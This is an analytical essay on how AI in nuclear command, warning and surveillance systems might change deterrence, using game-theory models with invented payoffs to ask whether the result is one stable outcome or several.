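# Does AI Lead Nuclear Deterrence to One Outcome or Many?

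## Deterrence, equilibrium and the places AI enters nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, count nine countries that now have them. The United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of their nuclear forces during the Cold War. Governments are now deciding how much artificial intelligence (AI) to add, above all machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Strategists disagree about where those decisions lead. Nuclear weapons may be so destructive that every government ends up equally cautious, whatever software it runs, or the outcome may depend on what each country automates and what its rivals believe about that automation.

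### Deterrence and the second strike

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) described two ways a state can dissuade an attacker. It can build defences too strong to overcome, or it can threaten a punishment that outweighs anything the attacker would gain. Waltz used the word "deterrence" only for the threat of punishment. A purely deterrent force cannot block an attack, so its owner relies on the attacker's fear of retaliation.

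That threat does little to deter an attacker who can destroy the weapons behind it. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States acquire it mainly by hiding and moving their weapons on submarines or truck-mounted launchers. To defeat it, an attacker needs a counterforce capability. In the strict sense that Waltz preferred, a country has this capability only if its first strike could leave the enemy with so few missiles and bombers that the attacking country would reluctantly accept the full retaliation those weapons could deliver.

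When both sides' forces are so exposed that each could disarm the other in one surprise attack, each has a reason to strike simply because the other might. How strong that reason is depends on the first-strike advantage, which is how much a state improves its chance of winning by attacking before the other side does.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. It does not rule out war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses a similar definition and adds that a war between stable rivals would have to be a deliberate choice by a government that saw its core interests at stake. Some scholars, such as Zatsepina (2026) in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, also require that states have no incentive to race for more nuclear arms.

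### A game with one equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players (here, states), the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A best response is the action that gives a player its highest payoff given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each state, in which every choice is a best response to the others, so no state gains by changing its own choice alone.

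The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. States A and B both have well-hidden second-strike forces. Each can either strike immediately or wait and fire only after an attack. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and zero stands for continued peace.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −90, −95 |
| **A strikes** | −95, −90 | −100, −100 |

If A expects B to wait, waiting gives A a payoff of 0 and striking gives it −95, because B can retaliate with hidden weapons that survive the strike. If A expects B to strike, waiting gives A −90 and striking gives it −100, because A's weapons are safe where they are and firing them all at the outset only enlarges the exchange. A does better by waiting in both cases, and so does B. The game therefore has one equilibrium, in which both wait, and neither government has to guess the other's intentions to reach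 it. This result depends heavily on the −90 payoff, which assumes that A does not have to fire its weapons quickly to avoid losing them.

### Waltz's argument for a single outcome

Waltz argued that nuclear weapons put every pair of rivals in roughly this position. His argument is the strongest reason to expect one outcome regardless of country, though he was not writing about machine learning.

Waltz began with the difference between losing a conventional war and losing a nuclear one. Governments have often gambled on conventional war because they expected any defeat to be distant and survivable, but a government that attacks a nuclear state puts its own cities at risk. He concluded that a country can sensibly start a conventional war if success is probable, but can sensibly attack a nuclear state only if success is certain. The defender can therefore deter an attack without convincing anyone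 that it would retaliate, as long as retaliation remains possible.

The table's invented figures can be extended to show how far a small possibility goes. Let a strike that draws no reply be worth 10 to the attacker, and let any reply at all, even one warhead on one city, bring the −95 above. If *p* is the probability of a reply, striking a rival that waits is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 95*p*, or 10 − 105*p*. That beats peace only when *p* is below 10/105, about 9.5%. Now give the defender 20 warheads, and give the attacker the same independent chance of destroying each one. At 90% per warhead, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. At 99% it is still 18%. The attacker needs about 99.5% against every warhead before the strike looks worthwhile. Real planners have offered much less: in 1962, Waltz recalled, the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles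 in Cuba and would not guarantee the rest. (The arithmetic does lean on the word "independent". A method that exposed all 20 warheads together would upset it.)

Waltz also thought nuclear deterrence could work even when leaders miscalculate. An attacker that misjudges a conventional balance may start a war and lose it, but a leader who cannot tell whether retaliation would destroy two cities or ten has the same reason to hold back in either case. He therefore thought small arsenals would be enough, and suggested that a minor nuclear power might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its neighbours suspect it had more.

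Waltz's argument also did not require wise rulers. He observed that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya both grew careful when punishment threatened their hold on power. In a later essay, *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he went further and wrote that having nuclear weapons "overwhelms the character of the states that possess them". If nuclear weapons also overwhelm differences in software, countries will behave alike even though they adopt AI in different ways.

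Waltz's historical evidence, that states with nuclear weapons have never fought one another, is too strong a claim. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists large-scale conventional exchanges between the two among the new strains on nuclear command systems. Still, no nuclear-armed state has used nuclear weapons against another. Waltz's theory explains that record, but luck might too, and people made nearly all of the judgments during that period.

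Waltz also set three conditions for his argument. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and retaliate. Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. The weapons must not be open to accidental or unauthorised use. Waltz believed that governments could meet these conditions without much difficulty. Scott Sagan, his opponent in a long debate, disagreed. *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan's reply, used organisation theory to challenge Waltz's faith in "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". Large organisations with their own routines and interests run nuclear forces, and they may not act as a rational state would.

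### Three meanings of "it depends on implementation"

People who reject Waltz's prediction often say that AI's effect on deterrence depends on how countries implement it. This can mean three different things, which the invented numbers help to distinguish.

A single game may have several equilibria. Suppose both forces are now half exposed. An attacker faces an even chance of a reply, so striking a waiting rival is worth 10 × 0.5 − 95 × 0.5, or −42.5. A state that waits while its rival strikes loses its cities and most of its weapons, for a payoff of −120. If both strike, each still gets −100. If A expects B to wait, A gets 0 by waiting and −42.5 by striking, so it waits. If A expects B to strike, A gets −120 by waiting and −100 by striking, so it strikes. B reasons the same way, so both waiting and both striking are equilibria. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt. The game of chicken,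 in which each side wants to stand firm if the other will give way, also has more than one equilibrium. In the game described here, two countries with identical AI could end up at peace or at war, depending on what each expected of the other.

Another claim is that different uses of AI create different games. This is almost certainly true, since software that finds submarines and software that transmits launch orders change different payoffs. But different games can have the same equilibrium, so the claim alone doesn't show that AI leads to many outcomes. In the table's case of well-hidden forces, if better surveillance cuts the chance of a reply from 100% to 80%, the payoff from striking a waiting rival rises from −95 to −74, but both sides still wait if nothing else changes.

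The strongest claim is that each game has exactly one equilibrium, and that it differs from game to game. If surveillance of the exposed forces in the earlier example improves until the chance of a reply is 1%, striking a waiting rival is worth about 9, which is better than peace, and striking is still the better answer to a strike. In the only equilibrium, both sides strike and lose 100, although both would have preferred that neither strike. Someone who knew the technology could predict the result without knowing what the two governments expected.

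In its proper, strongest sense, "it depends on implementation" means that changing the implementation changes the predictable outcome. In a weaker sense, it means that implementation changes the game, which leaves open whether anyone behaves differently. It cannot mean only that a game has several equilibria, because then the outcome varies with expectations while the implementation stays fixed. Both kinds of dependence can occur together, since a country's choices about AI may decide whether it faces a game with one equilibrium or two. Waltz could have granted that the games differ, but he would have denied that the differences are ever large enough to matter among states with second-strike forces.

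### Where AI can enter

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of systems leaders use to receive warning, make decisions and send orders. Hays takes five functions of the American system from the government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting plans, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and executing presidential orders, and directing the forces. Designers follow an "always/never" rule, under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never without that order. AI could assist with each of the five functions. It can also affect deterrence from outside NC3, through its use in finding an enemy's weapons and in conventional war.

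Surveillance and targeting affect whether part of the force can survive, which is a condition Waltz sets. Horowitz describes drones that could follow mobile launchers, seabed sensors in chokepoints such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and algorithms that merge the data fast enough for nearly real-time tracking. The hiding side can use AI too. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests splicing fake imagery into satellite feeds and using underwater drones to imitate a missile submarine.

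In early warning, pattern recognition might detect a launch sooner and restore some of the decision time that leaders have lost to faster missiles. But developers have no large collection of real nuclear attacks on which to train such a system, as Horowitz points out, so they would have to simulate the data, and an adversary might hack or deceive the resulting system. The best-known false alarm, in 1983, involved no machine learning. The Soviet Oko system signalled incoming American missiles, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz worries that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it, could make a future officer in Petrov's position less likely to object.

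Decision support covers the intelligence summaries, forecasts of an enemy's moves and comparisons of options that reach leaders and their staffs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, thinks the risk here is easy to underrate. A language model might contribute to a routine assessment unrelated to nuclear weapons, and that assessment might later feed into nuclear planning with no label showing its origin.

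The most familiar worry is automated launch and retaliation. By most accounts, if the Soviet Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and found no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Analysts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Countries can also automate the vehicle that carries the weapon. Russia has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater craft with a nuclear warhead, though Horowitz notes controversy over how close it is to deployment.

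AI may also speed up conventional war, even if it isn't used in nuclear systems. A government that fears losing its forces or leaders within hours may adopt launch on warning, firing as soon as sensors report an attack, or pre-delegation, giving commanders advance authority to launch. Either policy weakens Waltz's safeguard against firing on a false alarm. Horowitz's partial reply is that nuclear war plans already assume a conventional war that is going badly and leaves little time, so extra speed may change them less than expected.

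### What is public in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) states that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, and forecasts that the use of machine learning will grow. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Congress had already stated in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action.

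Accounts of actual use differ in emphasis. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but thought it almost certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reported that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some AI was going into the cybersecurity of NC3. By then the American military had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, page updated September 2026) describes integration as under way and the guardrails as missing. These accounts are compatible if AI has so far entered mostly at the edges of the nuclear system. That seems the most likely reading, but public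 evidence cannot confirm it.

Most of the detail that would confirm it is classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems in American NC3. Public statements like Cotton's give purposes and principles but do not identify which of those systems use machine learning, what data trained it or how often it errs. Herbert Lin of Stanford, cited in the Modern War Institute article, has observed that promises to keep humans "in the loop" often leave unclear whether they cover the assessment of early-warning data. Outsiders know even less about Russia, which reportedly keeps Perimeter in service. Horowitz considers the evidence too thin for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on strategic stability. Rival governments have spies as well as public documents, but they too must estimate how much of a force would survive an attack,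 how reliable its warning is and who or what can order retaliation. These factors determine the payoffs, so a government may not know which game it is playing.

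## How the first-strike advantage sets the number of equilibria

Suppose each government knows what a war would cost and how much a surprise attack would help, and knows that its rival knows this too. Game theorists call this complete information. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) presents a small model of the decision to attack in which each side's cost of attacking is private. If those costs are made public, the game is simple enough to solve by hand, and the size of the first-strike advantage determines whether peace, war or both can be an equilibrium.

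### The attack game

Two states each hold half of a territory worth 1 in total. Each chooses to attack or wait without seeing the other's choice. If both wait, each keeps its half, for a payoff of 0.5. If either attacks, there is a war and the winner takes the whole territory. War reduces each side's payoff by φ (phi), whoever started it, and attacking reduces each attacker's payoff by a further *c*. A state that attacks alone wins with probability 0.5 + θ, where θ (theta) is the first-strike advantage and lies between 0 and 0.5. If both attack, each is equally likely to strike first, so each wins with probability 0.5.

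The table gives one state's expected payoff when it values territory in proportion to its size (linear utility).

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.5 | 0.5 − θ − φ |
| **Attack** | 0.5 + θ − φ − *c* | 0.5 − φ − *c* |

The state's best response can depend on which column the rival chooses. If the rival waits, attacking changes the state's payoff by θ − φ − *c*, so the state gains by attacking only when θ is greater than φ + *c*. If the rival attacks, attacking changes the payoff by θ − *c*, so the state gains whenever θ is greater than *c*. The cost of war, φ, drops out in the second case because a state that is sure of being attacked bears that cost whatever it does and can affect only who strikes first.

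### One equilibrium, then two, then one

With invented values of 0.3 for φ and 0.1 for *c*, the two thresholds are 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows one value of θ from each of the three ranges they create.

| θ | Both wait | Attack alone | Both attack | Wait and be attacked | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | Peace and war |
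| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.25 | War |

When θ is below 0.1, a surprise attack helps so little that even a state expecting to be attacked does better by waiting, so peace is the only equilibrium. When θ is above 0.4, each state does better by attacking whatever the other does. War is then the only equilibrium, even though it gives each side a payoff of 0.1 instead of the 0.5 it would get under peace. Between these thresholds, each state wants to match the other, so peace and war are both equilibria.

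Rivals in this middle range are not all equally safe. Let *p* be the probability that a state assigns to being attacked. Attacking then changes its expected payoff by θ − *c* − (1 − *p*)φ, which is positive when *p* exceeds 1 − (θ − *c*)/φ. With θ at 0.2, a government would have to think an attack more than 67% likely before striking. With θ at 0.35, 17% is enough. The game still has two equilibria, but the second pair of rivals needs far more confidence in each other to stay at peace. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each side attacks at random with exactly this probability. It is hard to imagine a government doing that.)

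A technology that raised θ from 0.05 to 0.2 would therefore add war as an equilibrium, and one that raised it from 0.35 to 0.45 would remove peace as an equilibrium. Determining whether AI raises θ at all requires empirical evidence from outside the model.

### What a more terrible war changes

Waltz's argument rested on the destructiveness of nuclear war, which the model represents with a high φ. The distance between the two thresholds is φ, so a more destructive war widens the range of θ with two equilibria. Once φ reaches 0.4 in this example, the upper threshold is 0.5 and θ cannot pass it. Peace is then always an equilibrium, but attack by both sides is also an equilibrium whenever θ is above 0.1, however destructive war would be.

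A high cost of war makes the war equilibrium hard to reach. If φ is 10, meaning the cost of war is ten times the value of the territory, and θ is 0.2, a government would attack only if it were 99% sure of being attacked. This is close to what Waltz expected. He also required that forces be able to survive a first strike. Greater survivability lowers θ, and if θ falls below *c*, the war equilibrium disappears.

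The weak point in this reassurance is the assumption that φ stays the same whoever strikes first. As the earlier figures on exposed forces showed, an attacker that is nearly certain to destroy its rival's arsenal can expect to escape most of the cost. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence, includes a nuclear standoff for comparison and gives a formula for this trade-off. If π is the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* a cost paid either way, striking a rival that would otherwise have waited is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. As π approaches 1, *D* has almost no effect on this threshold. For nuclear weapons, θ and φ are therefore linked, and a technology that exposed hidden forces would raise θ while lowering the attacker's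 share of φ.

### When one side has the larger advantage

Baliga and Sjöström assumed that the two sides differ only in their private costs. Countries that adopt AI differently may also differ in their first-strike advantage, so let A's be 0.45 and B's 0.15, with φ and *c* as before. If both attack, each still has an even chance of striking first. A wins 95% of the time when it strikes first and 35% when it strikes second, so it wins 65% overall. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

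| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.25 |
| **A attacks** | 0.55, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.05 |

A does better by attacking, whatever B does. B would prefer to wait if A waited, since peace gives it 0.5 and attacking gives it 0.25. But B knows that A will attack, and in that case B gets −0.05 by attacking and −0.25 by waiting, so B attacks too and war is the only equilibrium.

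B would attack even if its own advantage were zero, because it would get −0.125 by attacking and −0.25 by waiting. A country that had adopted nothing new could therefore have a reason to strike first because its rival had. Despite its lead, A ends up with 0.25, half of what it would have got from peace. Peace is an equilibrium here only if the larger of the two advantages is no more than 0.4, and war stops being one only if their average falls below 0.1.

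A would therefore gain by making B's forces harder to destroy. Some American analysts made this argument around 1960, suggesting that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened sites (Jervis 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). In the example, cutting A's advantage from 0.45 to 0.35 would restore the peaceful equilibrium, though the war equilibrium would remain.

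Laboratory experiments offer some support for the danger of imbalance. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2019), paired participants earned money over 13 rounds and could buy "rockets" for one Australian dollar each. For another A$1.50, a player with more rockets could wipe out the other's past earnings and 90% of the value of later ones. A strike between equals ruined both. When one player started half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be equal, strikes rose sharply. Strikes never earned the attacker any money, and the only equilibrium the paper derives has no arms and no attacks, yet some players attacked anyway. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan 2014), the earlier experiment on which this one builds, found no sign of pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and the later paper reports that this fear led as many as 80% of participants to strike.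 Real governments have more to lose and more time to think than people playing for a few dollars, but the results still count against assuming that a game whose only equilibrium is peaceful will produce peace.

### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Two of the three ranges correspond to well-known games. Between the thresholds, the attack game is a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, as Jervis tells it, hunters will all eat well if they all help trap a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter's first choice is to cooperate, and he deserts only because he suspects that someone else will.

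Above the upper threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Greed for that outcome and fear that the other player will defect both give each player a reason to defect, so defecting is the only rational choice if the game is played once.

In both games the players' actions are strategic complements, meaning that an action becomes more attractive when the other side takes it too. This is true of the attack game at every value of θ, because a rival's attack raises a state's gain from attacking by φ. Strategic complements make several equilibria possible but do not guarantee them.

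Strategic substitutes are actions that become less attractive when the other side takes them too. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The attack game cannot turn into chicken, because chicken requires a way to avoid war by giving in, and a state that is attacked is at war whether it fights or not. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models a contest in which a state can give in. Each state may push its troops into disputed land and demand a larger share. If only one does so, the other can concede. War follows if it refuses or if both push forward.

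With the earlier numbers, this contest is a game of chicken when θ is zero. A state that refused a demand would win half the time and lose 0.3 from fighting, so its expected payoff would be 0.2 and it will accept any share of at least that much. The best demand is therefore 0.8 of the territory. Pushing forward reduces a state's payoff by 0.1, so a state that faces no resistance gets 0.7. Mutual restraint gives 0.5, conceding gives 0.2 and war gives 0.1. If neither side randomises, there are two equilibria, and in each, one side pushes forward while the other concedes. Both equilibria avoid war, but they differ in who gets most of the land. War happens if both sides push forward, each expecting the other to concede.

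| Game | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both hold back | Strike alone | Both strike | Hold back alone |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Strike alone | Both hold back | Both strike | Hold back alone |
| Chicken | Push alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both push |

Jervis used these games to explain the security dilemma, in which many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also threaten another country's trade and colonies. Jervis argued that the dilemma depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. He judged that second-strike forces have the same effect as a strong defence, partly because both sides can have them at once and each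 can protect its own for much less than the other would spend trying to overcome them.

Jervis also wrote that the game shifts to chicken when war becomes the worst outcome for both sides. Baliga and Sjöström's 2019 model likewise produces substitutes when war is costly enough, but they add in a note that this result assumes a state can always avoid war by conceding. If states fear surprise attacks that lead straight to war, high costs combined with a large first-mover advantage can produce complements instead, so nuclear weapons don't necessarily turn the game into chicken. The same two nuclear rivals may therefore be playing chicken over a disputed border while facing a stag hunt, or a game with only the peaceful equilibrium, over their arsenals.

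### Why the same advice can prevent a war or start one

The stag hunt with θ at 0.2 and the chicken game above happen to mirror each other, which makes the effect of toughness easy to see. Suppose A does something, such as putting its forces on alert, that makes B think A is more likely to act aggressively. The table shows how much B would gain by acting aggressively itself.

| B's estimate that A will act aggressively | B's gain in the stag hunt | B's gain in chicken |
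|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 80% | +0.04 | −0.04 |

In the stag hunt, A's alert gives a rival that had meant to wait a reason to attack. In chicken, an alert leads a rival that had meant to push forward to hold back. Reassurance calms a frightened rival in the stag hunt but encourages an opportunistic one in chicken.

Outsiders' influence also depends on whether the two sides' actions are complements or substitutes. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström added an extremist who broadcasts messages to both sides. When actions are complements, a hawkish extremist can make both sides more aggressive. When they are substitutes, a hawkish extremist has no influence, but a dovish one can lead one side to back down, though it also makes the other bolder.

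The rule that toughness provokes a rival in games of complements has at least one exception. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2019 paper, a state can invest in defences to reduce its own cost of war. In the contest over territory, cutting that cost from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the smallest share the state would accept from 0.2 to 0.3. Its rival could then demand only 0.7, and would have less reason to demand anything. When the cost of war is low enough for this effect to operate, the investment benefits the state whether actions are complements or substitutes. When the cost is so high that the state would concede everything anyway, the effect disappears, and whether the investment helps again depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes.

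Governments have struggled to tell which game they were in. Jervis thought that British leaders, who believed that fear and miscalculation had caused the First World War, treated Hitler as a nervous defender of the status quo and so helped bring on the Second. Their explanation of the First World War is itself disputed. Baliga and Sjöström note that it is often cited as a war of mutual fear, but that the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany was seeking to expand.

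### More states, more rounds and divided governments

The attack game has two players, each of which behaves like a single person and decides once. Adding players need not change the number of equilibria. Suppose, crudely, that a state with several rivals faces the same payoffs as before if at least one of them attacks. The thresholds stay at 0.1 and 0.4. But when the first-strike advantage θ is 0.2, a state with one rival attacks if it thinks that rival is more than 67% likely to attack, while a state with eight independent rivals attacks if it thinks each is more than about 13% likely to. If states have different advantages, one state above 0.4 is enough to rule out peace. Alliances could reassure a state that can count on its allies, but Jervis thought the security dilemma insoluble when each state fears that many others would join an attack on it.

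Repeating the game tends to add equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma with θ at 0.45, attacking a peaceful rival yields only 0.05 more than peace, while each later round of mutual attack yields 0.4 less. If both states threatened to answer one attack with attacks in every later round, peace would become an equilibrium as long as each state valued the next round at more than about 11% of the present one. Permanent war would also remain an equilibrium. This reasoning applies much better to arms purchases and border probes than to a disarming nuclear strike, after which the victim may have no later round in which to retaliate.

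Repetition can also postpone a conflict. In an example in the 2019 paper, each side has a 20% chance of making a territorial demand if the game is played once. If the same players expect a second period, neither makes a demand in the first, because a rival that has lost land will fight harder to recover it. The 20% chance then returns in the second period. Each version of the example has only one equilibrium.

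The assumption that a state acts as one person is harder to fix, because the thresholds describe what a government would choose, and its officers may choose differently. Baliga and Sjöström cite the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France sent expeditions to claim land. Local commanders took steps that neither government had foreseen, and the two countries went to war although neither had wanted to.

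Timing may matter most of all. The war equilibrium in the middle range exists only because each side must choose without seeing what the other has done. Suppose instead that A moves first and B can watch. With θ at 0.2, A gets at most 0.3 by attacking and 0.5 by waiting, since B will see that A has waited and will wait too. Peace is then the only equilibrium. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) reached a similar result in a model where each side suspects that the other may be bent on attack. In that model, war is always an equilibrium when both sides move at once, but it stops being one when one side moves first, the other sees the move fairly reliably, and the first mover's suspicion is low. Jervis had made the practical point decades earlier that a state that can survive an attack can wait and see what its rival does. Waiting stops protecting the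 peace if observers too often mistake a peaceful move for an attack.

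## How uncertainty about the adversary selects an outcome

When the attack game has both a peaceful and a warlike equilibrium, knowing every payoff is not enough to predict which will occur. Governments do not know every payoff, and their uncertainty can make the outcome easier to predict. If each government is unsure enough about how reluctant the other is to attack, only one of the two equilibria remains, and it may be the warlike one.

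### Private costs and cutoffs

Suppose both governments still know the first-strike advantage θ and the cost of war φ, but each knows only its own cost of attacking, *c*. Game theorists call such a private characteristic the player's type. The cost can reflect psychological, moral, economic and political considerations peculiar to one country or leader, as Baliga and Sjöström (2004) mention in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Each government knows how likely different costs are for its rival, but can infer nothing about the rival's cost from its own.

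Let *p* be the probability that a state assigns to being attacked. As before, attacking instead of waiting changes its expected payoff by θ − *c* − (1 − *p*)φ. The state therefore uses a cutoff strategy, attacking if its cost *c* is below θ − φ + *p*φ and waiting if *c* is higher. The cutoff rises with *p*, which is the probability that the rival's cost is below the rival's own cutoff. In equilibrium, each state's cutoff is a best response to the other's.

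Suppose φ is 0.3 and θ is 0.35 (all the numbers in these examples are invented). The cutoff is then 0.05 + 0.3*p*. A state with a cost below 0.05 attacks even if it is certain the rival will wait. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström call this type a dominant strategy hawk, shortened here to "hawk". A state with a cost above 0.35 is a dove, which waits even if it is certain the rival will attack. A state with a cost in between is a security-seeker, which waits if it is certain the rival will wait and attacks if it is certain the rival will attack.

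### The Hobbesian trap, step by step

Suppose each side's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.34. About 15% of types are then hawks, the rest are security-seekers, and there are no doves. Every type, including the hawks, would be better off if both sides waited than if both attacked.

The hawks will attack, so every state must expect at least a 15% chance of attack. That raises the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.094, and 28% of types now attack. Each state must then expect a 28% chance of attack, which raises the cutoff again.

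| Step | Chance of attack each state must reckon with | Types that attack have costs below | Share of types that attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.05 | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.094 | 28% |
| 3 | 28% | 0.133 | 39% |
| 4 | 39% | 0.167 | 49% |
| 8 | 73% | 0.269 | 79% |
| 12 | 93% | 0.330 | 97% |
| 13 | 97% | 0.34 | 100% |

After 13 steps no type waits, and war is certain. Yet in 73% of possible pairings neither state is a hawk. If the two states in such a pair had known each other's types, peace would have been an equilibrium. This is the Hobbesian trap, in which states that prefer peace go to war because each fears the other will attack first. Baliga and Sjöström trace the idea to Hobbes, who wrote that even if "the wicked were fewer than the righteous", people would have to suspect everyone because they could not tell them apart.

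The hawks can be much rarer than 15%. The 2004 paper has a similar game in which two countries decide whether to build a new weapon. Suppose each country's cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a country loses 1.1 if only its rival has the weapon, and it gains 0.01 if only it has the weapon. Only 1% of types would build whatever the rival did, but the same elimination still ends with every type building, after 27 steps.

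The procedure proves that the game has no other equilibrium, but no cabinet reasons through 27 steps, or even 13, and real governments may stop much sooner. If both sides in the attack game reasoned only as far as step 3, each would attack with probability 39% and the chance of war would be 63%. That is still far above the 27% chance that at least one side is a hawk.

### Why doves stop the cascade

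If costs are instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, with θ and φ unchanged, hawks make up 10% of types and doves 30%. Elimination can now start from both ends. Fear of hawks leads types with costs up to 0.08 to attack, then those up to 0.098, then 0.109. Doves always wait, so the chance of being attacked is at most 70%, and no type with a cost above 0.26 has a reason to attack. That lowers the chance of an attack, which rules out attacking for types above 0.206, then above 0.174. The two sequences converge on 0.125. A state with that cost is indifferent, because 25% of types have lower costs and 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.125.

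Each side therefore attacks with probability 25%, and the chance of war is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. Only 19% of pairings include a hawk, so more than half of the wars are between two states that would each have left a trustworthy rival alone.

Doves stop the cascade because they never attack, however frightened they are. Since its rival might be a dove, even a very frightened security-seeker knows there is some chance the rival will wait, and it will wait too if its own cost of attacking is high enough. When costs went no higher than 0.34, security-seekers lacked this assurance because there were no doves.

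A state is a dove if its cost of attacking exceeds the first-strike advantage, θ, so technology that changes θ also changes the share of doves. In the earlier example, costs range from 0 to 0.34. If θ falls from 0.35 to 0.32, about 6% of types become doves, hawks shrink to the same share, and the chance of war drops from 100% to 75%. If θ falls to 0.30, no hawks remain and peace is the only equilibrium, so a drop of 0.05 turns certain war into certain peace. If costs were public and in the middle range, the same drop would leave both outcomes possible.

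### How much uncertainty it takes

Both of these games have a single equilibrium because costs are spread widely enough. With linear utility, Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that the density of types (the share of types per unit of cost) must be below 1/φ everywhere. Here 1/φ is 3.33. The density is 2.94 when costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.34, and 2 when they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5.

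The condition limits how strongly each side reacts to the other. If the rival's cutoff rises by 0.01, the chance of attack rises by 0.01 times the density, and the state's own cutoff rises by φ times that. When φ times the density is less than 1, every reaction is smaller than the change that caused it, so the cutoffs can settle in only one place. Another reason is that the condition requires types to be spread over a range of costs wider than φ. Security-seekers occupy a band exactly φ wide, from 0.05 to 0.35 in the example, so some types must be hawks or doves.

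A little uncertainty is not enough to select one outcome. Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, so that everyone is a security-seeker and the density is 5. All types wait if they expect peace and attack if they expect war, so both outcomes are equilibria, as they were when costs were public. The uncertainty also has to be mutual. In the 2004 model, no contagion occurs if one side's preferences are common knowledge, so a government has some reason to disclose its own.

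Uncertainty can therefore select a single outcome without bringing peace. When costs range from 0 to 0.5 and are public, war is certain in 19% of pairings, peace is certain in 45%, and the other 36% could end in either. The overall chance of war could be anywhere from 19% to 55%, depending on expectations. Hiding the costs fixes that chance at 44%.

The single outcome still depends on beliefs. Two governments that each have a true cost of 0.2 will fight if each thinks the other's cost lies between 0 and 0.34, but will remain at peace if each thinks it lies between 0 and 0.5. Their weapons and actual payoffs are the same in both cases. An analyst could therefore predict the result from their beliefs, but not from a count of their weapons alone.

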